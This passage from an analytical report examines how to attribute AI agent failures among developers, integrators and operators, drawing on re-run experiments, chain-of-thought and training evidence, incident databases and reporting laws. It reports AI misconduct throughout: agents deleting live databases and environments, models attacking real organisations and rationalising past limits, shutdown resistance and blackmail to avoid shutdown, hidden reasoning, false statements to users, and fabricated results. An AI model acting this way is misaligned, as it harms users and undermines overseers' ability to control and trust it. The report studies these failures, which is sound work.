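Looking up the order appears as influential as the decision, but only because redrawing the lookup gives the agent another chance to decide. Shah therefore selects the latest step whose effect is statistically distinguishable from zero, called the point of commitment. In the table this is the decision to refund, since redrawing any later step never saves the money. The step selected depends partly on the number of runs, because with too few, a small effect at a late step may be indistinguishable from zero, and the rule will select an earlier step.

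Redrawing also misses consistent weaknesses. If the model wrongly follows the instruction every time, a new draw gives the same decision and no step shows any effect, even though the model is at its least reliable. The method finds decisions that could easily have gone the other way. To test for a consistent weakness, an investigator has to change something other than the draw. Shah's software can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the earlier history, or switch to a different model from a chosen step onwards.

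An expert with the full PocketOS trace and a simulated copy of Railway's old API could restore the moment after the agent found the token and run Claude Opus 4.6 from there 300 times. If it deleted the volume in three of those runs, the deletion was unusual for that model in that situation. If it did so in 290, the expert could try another model, add a rule against deleting cloud volumes, or remove the token from the file, and see which change lowered the rate.

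### A test with known answers

When two steps cause a failure together, redrawing one step at a time cannot show how much each contributed. For such cases, Shah uses the Shapley value, which averages each step's contribution over different sets of steps that keep their original actions while the rest are redrawn.

Shah tested the calculation on a small artificial system with three steps. Harm occurs only if two particular steps both go wrong, and the third has no effect. The correct total is 0.91, which implies that each of the two steps goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. Redrawing both gives a 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 chance of harm, so keeping the original bad actions raises the chance by 1 − 0.09 = 0.91. The two steps are symmetrical, so each should receive half the total, or 0.455. The software estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for these steps and almost nothing for the third, with a total of 0.909.

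By contrast, redrawing one step at a time should credit the later step with 0.70 and the earlier step with 0.91, because redrawing the earlier step also redraws the later one. These credits add up to 1.61, much more than the total to be shared.

This is good evidence that the arithmetic works, but Shah validated the method only on artificial systems with known causes. The demonstrations used simulated tools, which may behave differently from real ones. A real agent may send emails or delete files, and nobody can safely repeat those actions hundreds of times.

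The method also tests only whole steps, so it cannot locate a fault within a step. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* reports that, in one group of failures, redrawing a step rescued 12 of 67 cases in which the scaffold had altered a command and 29 of 53 in which it had not. A successful rescue is therefore weak evidence about whether the scaffold was at fault.

### Other methods that change a step

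CausalFlow, by Bonagiri and colleagues, replaces a step with a corrected version. A language model proposes three small corrections, and the step counts as responsible if at least one of them turns the failure into a success. CausalFlow reports repairing 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%), but it re-executed the corrected run only for programming tasks, which account for 201 of the repairs. For arithmetic and web research, a model predicted whether the correction would have worked.

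Even when correcting a step makes a run succeed, that does not prove the step was faulty. Correcting the last answer can often rescue a run, whoever introduced the mistake. If a scaffold gives a model the wrong file and the model could have detected the error, correcting either the scaffold or the model may fix the run.

DoVer, a debugging system for multi-agent products, first reads the log for suspected causes of the failure. It then edits a plan or message at a saved point and runs the system from there. Testing only the suspected causes limits the number of experiments, but the product must be able to save and restore its state. *AgenTracer* instead used replays with corrected actions and deliberately planted errors to label training data for a small model. The trained model only reads transcripts. Jin and colleagues report that it finds the labelled step in 37.3% of the short Who&When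 transcripts and 20.7% of the long ones.

| Method | What it changes | Does it execute the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal Agent Replay | Lets the same model decide again | Yes, many times, with simulated tools in the demonstrations |
| CausalFlow | Substitutes a corrected step | For programming tasks; otherwise a model predicts the outcome |
| DoVer | Edits a plan or message at a saved point | Yes |
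| AgenTracer | Corrects actions or plants errors | Yes, to create training data; not when it diagnoses a new failure |

### The demand for executed counterfactuals

Pakhomov and Nijkamp want a stricter standard for claims that something in an agent's history caused it to fail. They say the investigator should restore the state partway through the run, measure how closely the replay matches the original, change only the suspected part of the history, and let the agent continue. They accept a method that skips this experiment if researchers have validated it on a representative set of cases where the experiment was run.

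Pakhomov and Nijkamp mainly argue that a transcript is not enough to tell whether something caused a failure or just happened to be present. They looked at 9,199 runs in which attacks on agents had succeeded. In 84.9% of them, the malicious content had arrived in a response from an online service. That figure mostly reflects the benchmark's design, because its designers had built 84.6% of the classified tasks that way. After adjusting for the type of attack and the behaviour it targeted, the researchers could not tell whether service responses were more dangerous than local files. Similarly, when an operator reports that most of its failures involved one supplier's component, that component may have been present without causing them.

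An investigator can change the history by repairing an earlier error, planting a new one, substituting neutral text of the same length, or keeping the text identical and attributing it to a different source. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment of the last kind, in which researchers moved a false claim from the model's own reasoning into a message from a user, a tool or a memory file. Models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often after the move. So how a scaffold labels text, which the integrator chooses, can affect whether the model catches an error.

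These experiments require a lot of computation. For a run of 30 steps, generating 100 new continuations from each step takes as much work as about 1,550 complete runs, and an estimated failure rate near 50% would still have a margin of error of about plus or minus ten percentage points. The Shapley calculation requires even more work, because 30 steps can form more than a billion different groups. Shah avoids testing them all by sampling, which makes the result less precise.

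The benefit may also be modest. When Chen and colleagues let a judge re-run the system to check its diagnoses, the judge's accuracy at identifying the failing step rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, and its accuracy at identifying the component hardly changed. This is weak evidence against full experiments because the judge made only limited changes and, according to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, followed each one for only three more steps.

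Cost matters less in a dispute than in everyday debugging. The parties usually disagree about only a few steps, so an expert need not test the rest. If the loss is large, even thousands of runs may cost little compared with the claim. Replaying a run faithfully is a harder problem than cost, especially with hosted models. The demand by Pakhomov and Nijkamp seems right for a finding that names a company, but excessive for an engineer deciding what to repair first. Reading the transcript is still a sensible way to choose what to test.

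### From steps to companies

Companies supply components, so the experiment that best fits a dispute between them replaces whole components, as Kaya and colleagues did with models and databases. The same design can test who caused a sudden rise in failures.

In the following example, all facts and numbers are invented. An operator's agent used to delete a wrong file in 1% of tasks. Then the developer released a new model and the integrator released a new scaffold, and the rate rose to 12%. The developer blames the scaffold and the integrator blames the model. An expert tests all four combinations on the same tasks:

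| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1% | 2% |
| New model | 2% | 12% |

Each change alone adds one percentage point. If the effects simply added up, both changes together would give 3%, so the other nine points come from the combination. Perhaps the new model often sends several commands in one reply, while the new scaffold requires approval for only the first. The old scaffold checked every command, and the old model rarely sent more than one.

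The Shapley value divides the 11-point increase equally. If the new model comes first, it adds one point, and if it comes second, it adds ten. Its share is the average:

½ × (2 − 1) + ½ × (12 − 2) = 5.5 points

The scaffold's share is also 5.5 points.

Without tests of the two mixed combinations, the operator would probably blame whoever released an update last. If the model had changed on Monday and the scaffold on Thursday, the failure rate would have risen from 1% to 2% and then to 12%, so the scaffold would have seemed to cause ten of the 11 percentage points. If the order had been reversed, the model would have seemed to cause those ten points.

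The experiment also helps estimate what caused a single incident. Going back to either the old model or the old scaffold lowers the failure rate from 12% to 2%. If neither the new model nor the new scaffold prevented failures that would otherwise have happened, each was necessary for about ten in every 12 failures. So for any one deleted file, there is about an 83% chance that the new model was a but-for cause, and the same chance for the new scaffold. These chances add up to more than 100% because most of the failures needed both.

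The number of runs limits what the expert can conclude. With 1,000 runs of each combination, the nine-point combined effect would have a margin of error of about 2.4 points, so it would be clearly distinguishable from zero. The one-point effects would have a margin of about 1.1 points, so either could be zero. Each additional possible cause doubles the number of combinations. Testing the four contributors to the PocketOS deletion would take 16 combinations, or 16,000 runs at the same precision.

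The mixed combinations may also behave strangely. For example, an old model that doesn't understand a new scaffold's tools may stop before the dangerous step. That run would count as safe even though the agent had not done the job, so the expert should report how many tasks each combination completed as well as how many ended in harm. The tasks should resemble the operator's real work, because a test set with few multi-command tasks would hide most of the problem.

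### What a swap experiment cannot settle

As with the but-for test, the result depends on what replaces the suspect component. The old model may have been unusually safe, and a developer could fairly point out that a competitor's model fails just as often with the new scaffold. The size of the combined effect also depends on how the expert assumes separate effects combine. If each change doubles the risk, the expected rate with both is 4%, and the combination would account for eight percentage points instead of nine.

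Above all, the experiment cannot show which party ought to have prevented the combination. The developer may have announced months earlier that the new model would send several commands at once, giving the integrator time to adapt its scaffold, or it may have replaced the model under an unchanged name without giving the integrator a chance to test it. The integrator may have promised that every command would require approval, or it may have warned the operator to turn on a stricter setting, and the operator may have ignored the warning. The four failure rates and the equal split would be the same in each case.

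## Evidence from a model's reasoning and training

Re-runs and swap experiments show how often a model takes a harmful step, but not why. Evidence about why comes from the model's written reasoning, its training and the activity inside its network. The developer usually holds most of this evidence. The exception is the agent's own explanation, which any user can get by asking it what happened.

### Explanations after the event

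The "confession" in the PocketOS case was an explanation of this kind. To produce one, the scaffold sends the model the transcript so far with the user's question added, and the model generates a likely continuation. Unlike a human witness, who may remember something that the documents leave out, the model has only the transcript, which may include earlier reasoning that the user cannot see. Its answer is therefore a new interpretation of that transcript.

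Anthropic tested such answers in an assessment published on 9 September 2026. Several Claude models had attacked real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises, after a configuration error left them connected to the internet. Researchers cut the transcripts off at chosen points, inserted questions and collected many answers. In 75% of samples, Claude Opus 4.7 answered that it was authorised to enter a company's system. But when the researchers asked who had authorised it, and whether that covered a real company's live system, it always answered that it had no permission. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers, and 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note.

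The researchers also gave Mythos 5's transcript to two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and asked whether the reasoning in it was biased. Both nearly always agreed that it was, but Mythos 5 itself agreed only about 23% of the time. A model can therefore confess to something another model did, and do so more often than the model that did it.

A confession can still provide leads. The PocketOS agent cited safety rules, which an investigator could compare with the instructions it had actually received.

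### Reasoning recorded during the run

The chain of thought is the text a model writes while working towards an answer or action. It is better evidence than a confession because the model wrote it before the dispute and not in response to an accusation. During its attack, for example, Opus 4.7 described the target in its chain of thought as a real website with real users, so it is hard to argue that the model had mistaken the company for a fictional one.

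But a model's chain of thought often omits what influenced its answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

A similar gap appeared in a much longer task during the 2026 incidents. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from the original run, one at a time, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. In its chain of thought during the original run, the model clearly identified such evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of all actions. It treated the results as part of a simulation 72% of the time and did not address the question 27% of the time. Some of this gap may come from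 the method, because the copies had to answer the question and the original model did not.

Anthropic had already drawn the wrong conclusion from this chain of thought. In July it reported that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based "solely on what Claude said it believed".

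Written reasoning can mislead automated reviewers too. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning. But in another incident, with an unreleased research model, the monitor flagged the run only because the model's reasoning mentioned the harm. Investigators should therefore review the actions both with and without the reasoning.

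Investigators should also ask whether the developer ever penalised a model for what it wrote in its chain of thought. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found penalising models for thoughts about cheating could lead them to hide the cheating. They add that public incident databases usually lack the chain of thought, because companies report voluntarily and consider it sensitive.

### Unclear instructions or a faulty model

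If an operator says the model disobeyed and the developer says the instruction was unclear, an expert can change the instruction and run the model again. A 2025 debate about shutdown illustrates this. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. The cause could have been a drive for self-preservation or a conflict between two instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown.

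Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* tested these explanations on Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar environment. The model ran a command to get each problem. On the third request, it learned that the next one would trigger the shutdown, before it could submit its answers. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately made that next request. They ran each version 1,000 times:

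| What the model was told | Compliant runs |
|---|---|
| Finish the problems; no advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown only after the answers are in | 100% |

The strict definition counted even harmless actions, such as trying to submit answers early, as failures to comply, so the model did not necessarily sabotage the shutdown in the 93% of runs outside the 7%. In the second version, whenever the model failed to comply, its chain of thought mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all of their 500 runs each. Google DeepMind concluded that ambiguity was the simpler explanation, without ruling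 out a mild preference for self-preservation. However, the third version both gave the shutdown priority and told the model to keep requesting problems, so the experiment does not show how much each change helped.

In Palisade's later work, clearer wording did not always stop models from resisting shutdown. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that stricter instructions mostly reduced resistance, but that Grok 4's rate rose from 93% to 97%. When Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording in its own environment, that wording worked less well than DeepMind's. The models in Palisade's trials were also less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. An integrator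 that puts a safety rule only in the system prompt may therefore get less protection than it expects.

A reader of Google DeepMind's post objected that an instruction can suppress a behaviour without revealing its cause. The model may have reasoned that avoiding shutdown would help it finish its task, but given more weight to an explicit order. The same objection applies in a commercial dispute. If a clearer instruction prevents the harm, the operator could have prevented it, but a competent model might have managed with the original wording. The expert should therefore also test the original instruction on other models. If most of them avoid the harm, the model is the more likely cause, and if most of them cause it, the instruction is.

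Anthropic experimented with edited transcripts and found a different pattern in each of two models. The original instructions had not said which systems the models could attack. Without edits, Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of re-runs. Adding a record that the company had existed for years hardly changed this rate (67%), but a notice on the company's system prohibiting access reduced it to 23%, and a direct message from the operator reduced it to zero. Because Opus 4.7 responded to clear limits, the missing instructions probably contributed to the attack.

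The evidence against Mythos 5 itself is stronger. When signs that the internet was real were added at the point where it chose its harmful plan, the share of runs in which it said the internet was real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it continued just as often. It stopped pursuing the original route only after an explicit statement that it had reached a live public system. When eight other Claude models received the same transcript, they held back on the next turn in 53% to 100% of samples, compared with about 23% for Mythos 5. That comparison covers a single turn, and the other models were continuing actions they had not chosen.

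The timing of an instruction also affects whether the model follows it. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of re-runs when a reminder of the task's limits came just before its next action, but in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. An operator may have given a clear rule that lost its effect during a long session. That would raise the question of whether the integrator should have designed the scaffold to repeat the rule.

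Incomplete instructions were also an issue in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately provided internet access. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that AISI listed five possible contributing factors, including that it had not explicitly told the agents which online actions were prohibited.

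Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious cases, including one in which a model submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the details. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions prohibited actions including logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but "did not rule out form submissions". On a page about an unsolved murder, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site contained no description. The gap in the instructions helps explain why the model submitted a form, but it hardly excuses the false claim to have seen someone. An expert could separate the two problems by running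 the task again with instructions that allow form submissions but prohibit false statements.

### Tracing behaviour to training

A developer can also look for the source of the behaviour in the model's training. Much of an agent's training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and software adjusts it to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If a flawed task gives high scores for cheating, the model may learn to cheat elsewhere. Investigators can search the training records for cheating that scored well, or change the training and compare the resulting models.

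Anthropic's classifiers flagged between 1.7% and 4.1% of episodes, depending on the model and the stage of training, as cases in which a model recognised a rule and then argued its way around it. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the environment was simulated. Many of these episodes involved faulty computer tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. Neither behaviour became more common as training went on. If training had consistently rewarded either one, that behaviour would probably have increased. Anthropic found no single root cause.

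Retraining gave clearer results. Researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it on a wider range of exercises in respecting limits, such as accepting that a task was impossible. This version averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. More of this training would therefore probably have reduced the problem, but the test used simulated scenarios and cannot prove that the training would have prevented the real attack.

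The investigation also uncovered a decision that could matter more in a dispute than the root cause. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early exercises of this kind and one without. The second scored slightly worse on alignment tests, within the normal variation between training runs, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers removing the exercises a mistake. Training for the second version also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the exercises. Still, investigators can learn from records of such a choice which alternative the developer had and what it knew at the time.

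Another test examined the effect of adding suspect training instead of removing it. Anthropic had trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged cheating to get higher scores. In a simplified simulation of an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, this variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight released models never did. The experiment shows that such training can produce this behaviour, but not that it caused any real incident.

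Developers may also attribute a model's behaviour to text they did not write. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) revisits earlier tests in which models from several companies sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic now believes the original source of Claude's behaviour was internet text portraying AI as evil. Even if that is correct, it shifts little responsibility away from the developer, which chose the training text and controlled all later training.

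Sometimes several changes together cause a failure, as may have happened when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter users. The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Ezell and colleagues explain that users may reward agreeable answers over correct ones, so the feedback change is a plausible contributor. But testing every combination of the three changes would require eight versions of the model, which could be very expensive.

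A customer harmed by such an update may not need that experiment. If the developer made all three changes, comparing the model before and after the update is enough to link the fault to the developer. Identifying which combination of changes caused the fault matters more for repairing the model or deciding whether the developer should have foreseen the problem.

### Readings of internal activity

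As a model processes text, it produces large sets of numbers called activations. Researchers use interpretability tools to try to work out what these numbers represent. Anthropic used one tool that translates activations into short descriptions and another that measures how closely they resemble the activations that usually precede a particular word. Mythos 5 referred to a simulated environment in its written reasoning at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the first tool produced a description indicating that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text indicated this.

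This might mean the model had information it did not write down, but the tool can also produce false descriptions. Some of its other results had an innocent explanation. For example, its description of the model as "building a justification for continuing" may only have summarised an argument the model was openly writing. Anthropic called the readings inconclusive on their own.

Anthropic says it most trusts the chain of thought and follow-up answers, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. In a dispute, edited re-runs seem more useful, because they measure what the model does and the other side can repeat them if it has access to the model. Internal readings are most useful for choosing which re-runs to try. Anthropic considers it meaningful evidence when both tools point to similar concepts, but warns that their results can still be hard to interpret with confidence.

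A party that relies on such a reading should also report what the tool produces in comparable runs where nothing went wrong. Anthropic did this for its unreleased research model. In 210 answers, the model wrote that it would not proceed against a real target but then continued with its task. The tool detected stable signs of rationalisation in ten of these answers, and no reliable sign in answers where the model acknowledged that the target was real and stopped. That makes a false alarm less likely, but the tool detected nothing in the other 200 answers, so the absence of such signs is weak evidence that a model did not rationalise.

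## What incident reports show about disputed AI failures

Outsiders rarely see traces, training records or a model's internal activity. They learn of most AI failures from news stories and public databases that collect them. Companies describe some failures themselves, and a few laws now require them to report the most serious ones to the authorities.

### Databases built from news stories

The largest recent study of such records, *Whose Risks Count?* (November 2026), combines three public databases: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Editors choose the entries in the first two, while the OECD's monitor groups news reports. Merging duplicates left the researchers with 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026, 6,129 of them from the OECD's monitor.

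Claude Opus 5.5 read each entry and its cited articles, then recorded who had provided the system (usually the integrator), who had deployed it (the operator) and who had supplied the component that failed. It supported each answer with a quotation. A smaller Claude model repeated the work on a tenth of the incidents. Their agreement scores, where 1 is perfect, were 0.86 to 0.92 for providers and 0.66 to 0.84 for deployers. News stories are probably clearer about who made a system than about who was using it.

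High agreement between coders means that they understood the articles in the same way, but the articles could still be wrong. Under the coding rules, coders can use only the articles and must count a harm alleged in a lawsuit as a reported harm. To name the supplier of the failed component, they also have to decide which component failed, which the parties often dispute.

The study does not report how often the provider and the deployer were different organisations, although its published data list both. The closest figure it gives is for component suppliers, such as the developer of a model used in another company's product. Counting them would have added only 53 incidents to the 1,901 in the main analysis, which covers companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). This probably understates the number of three-party cases, because Anthropic and OpenAI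 did not file such reports and were excluded. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

The databases' labels can also be misleading. In April 2026, hackers used Meta's AI support assistant to take over Instagram accounts, and the AI Incident Database lists both Meta and the hackers as deployers.

Even a perfectly coded database of news stories could not establish what caused a failure. The articles normally omit the trace, and several may repeat one person's account, as they did after the PocketOS deletion. The database also cannot show that one company's model fails more often than another's, because it leaves out the far more numerous runs in which nothing went wrong, and because press coverage favours large, English-speaking companies.

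Delay makes it harder to fill these gaps. In incidents where the researchers knew both dates, the date a database gave for the incident was a median of 117 days after the harm began. By then, a supplier that keeps customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days would have deleted those from when the harm began.

Companies seldom reported the incidents in their SEC filings, doing so in only 33 of the 1,901 cases (1.7%). But the filings can help show what a company knew beforehand. Tesla had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 93% of its incidents, and Meta before 41%. A company that has warned investors about a kind of failure will find it hard to argue later that nobody could have foreseen it. Many warnings are vague, however. One coder checked 94 incidents that companies had supposedly warned about and judged that 43 of the warnings described the harm only for the company's AI in general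 or for a different system.

### The 44 agent incidents in METR's report

For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, got access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies also told METR how they used agents internally. The report documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents exceeded their permissions and others made up results. METR rated each agent on how far it had knowingly gone beyond its task and what it had done to avoid detection.

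METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes incidents from three kinds of source. Some were in public documents, such as the system cards in which developers describe a model's tests and behaviour, but these rarely include the full transcript. Companies reported other incidents to METR privately, so the public depends on METR's description, which depends partly on the company's. The rest were cases of cheating in tests that METR ran itself, so it did not need a company's account of what had happened.

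The first two groups contain only what companies noticed and chose to share, so 44 is not a failure rate. METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks "routinely" took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to complete them. An operator could cite this as evidence that a model's harmful step belonged to a known pattern, but it would still need the records of its own case to show that the pattern explained the loss. METR wants outside investigators to have more access than it had for many of these incidents, including complete transcripts and the ability to run the models involved.

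### The Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their spending, went down in a mainland China region. The *Financial Times* reported that engineers had allowed Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, to make changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". According to GeekWire, the newspaper's four unnamed sources said the outage lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee told the *Financial Times* that engineers had let the agent work without human intervention and that the result was "entirely foreseeable".

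Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". An engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected, which the company called an access control problem and "not an AI autonomy issue" in a press statement quoted by The Stack. Amazon added that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, and that no customer had asked about the interruption. It has since required peer review for access to live systems.

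These accounts could both be true. Amazon did not deny in its rebuttal that Kiro had deleted the environment, and the newspaper's account does not rule out a badly configured role. If they are both true, the agent's command and the excessive permission both pass the but-for test. In that case, by saying "not AI", Amazon is making a claim about who should answer for the outage rather than what caused it.

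Amazon's comparison with other tools also leaves out the important question of who chose to delete the environment. A broad role allows any tool to delete an environment, but an ordinary script does so only if somebody wrote that command. The *Financial Times*' sources said that Kiro made the choice. In the opinion piece *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, cloud-cost consultant Quinn (2026) takes Amazon's position to be that the AI did what a person had told it to do.

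Kiro's trace would settle this, because it should contain the engineer's request, Kiro's plan and any request for approval. The role's permission history would show who gave it overly broad access. Amazon investigates its outages through an internal process called Correction of Error but never published its report on this one, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Amazon supplied the agent, used it and ran the service that failed, so, unlike in Crane's case, no outside customer could publish a competing account.

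Even the number of incidents was disputed. The *Financial Times* reported a second one, and Amazon called the claim that it had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the company had denied only that it affected AWS.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) describes both sides of the dispute. But a separate, machine-generated field lists "AI" as the entity presented as the main cause, so a researcher who used only that field would count the outage as an AI-caused failure. The five reports attached to the entry are three news stories based on the *Financial Times* article, Amazon's rebuttal and a post on a personal website.

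### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, a platform for building software. He wrote on social media that it had deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze", when nothing was supposed to change. Fortune reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin complained that the tool "ignores all orders". When he questioned the agent, it replied that it had acted without permission and called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part".

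Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible". He did not blame Lemkin. Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its recovery system and started work on a mode in which the agent could plan but not act.

Masad's response came close to accepting responsibility on the integrator's behalf, but it left the model's role open. Either the freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, which the model did not follow and the scaffold did not enforce, or Replit had a technical lock that failed. The planned new mode suggests that there was no effective lock. To settle this, an investigator would need the trace, including the exact wording of the freeze and everything in the model's input when it issued the command. Re-runs with other models could then show whether this one was unusually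 likely to violate the freeze. Fortune's account does not mention the model's developer.

In its explanation, the agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the database. He recovered the data himself, but if he had believed the agent, the public record might now describe a permanent loss. He told Fortune that he would challenge such a statement in future.

### The Minab school strike

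In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system had helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and it reportedly ran Claude at the time. If so, Anthropic was the developer, Palantir the integrator and the US military the operator.

Each party's position is known only from public statements and press reports. US officials cited in the press blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI (Newsweek, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, November 2026). Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision, but did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike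 (The Next Web, June 2026).

All of these statements could be true. Maven might have displayed an old record as designed, and an officer might have approved the target without checking the record's date. The software would then have had no fault in the narrow sense, but its design might still have made the mistake easier to make by presenting old information as current, even though the officer made the final decision.

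The target's history in Maven would be the most useful record. It should show when someone listed the building as a target, how old the images were, whether a model had summarised or ranked the information, which warnings were attached, and who approved the strike and how quickly. The military is the party most likely to hold that history, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026. Amodei's answer suggests that a developer may be unable to reconstruct what its model did inside a customer's system.

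### Reports that the law requires

Mandatory reports should be less dependent on who talks to the press. Three laws set out duties for AI companies, but they cover different parties and kinds of harm:

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of high-risk systems | Developers of frontier models, the most computationally expensive ones | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
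| Deadline | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for the most widespread or disruptive incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Must the report give a cause? | The first report may be incomplete, but the provider must investigate | No, only a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies | No, a description is enough |
| Must the company publish it? | No | No; the state publishes an anonymised summary each year | No |

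Article 73 covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. An operator that discovers such an incident must tell the provider first and then the authorities. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or that a causal link is reasonably likely. An integrator cannot avoid this duty by blaming the model, because the model is part of its system. It can more easily argue that the operator alone was at fault.

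The article also protects evidence. While investigating, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This would discourage an integrator from replacing the model or rewriting the system prompt before anyone else had examined them. But once the provider has informed the authorities, it can make changes without waiting for their permission. The rule also does not bind an outside service such as Railway, which could repair its API at once. An authority that wants the original system would therefore need to ask for a copy quickly. Few such reports are likely before December 2027, when the postponed rules for high-risk systems begin to apply.

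California's law, in force since January 2026, covers a short list of "critical safety incidents". These include injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Harm from a model combined with other software is excluded from the definition of catastrophic risk if the model did not materially contribute. Disputes between a developer and an integrator often center on whether the model materially contributed, and the developer is the first to judge this, when it decides whether to report.

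New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Neither state's law requires a report from a company that only builds on or uses someone else's model. In Europe the integrator has the main duty to report, although developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also report serious incidents to the AI Office. None of these laws puts all three parties' accounts in one public file.

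The EU and California reporting rules would probably not have required a report on any of the three disputes. The Kiro and Replit incidents injured nobody and involved coding tools, which are not normally high-risk under EU law. As for the third dispute, the EU's act excludes military systems, and California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

### Who speaks first and what disappears

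The first public account usually comes from someone with an interest in the outcome. Crane and Lemkin were customers who had lost data. The Amazon employees who spoke to the *Financial Times* may have wanted to protect colleagues from blame, and Amazon also had an interest because it sells AI agents. Such accounts may still be right, but later articles tend to focus on the same suspects as the first one.

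Internal documents can change before outsiders see them. In March 2026 Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that stopped customers from checking out. A document for an internal meeting first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents going back months, but someone removed the reference before the meeting, according to the *Financial Times*, which saw both versions. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports Amazon's reply that only one incident had involved AI tools and that none had involved "AI-written code". In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

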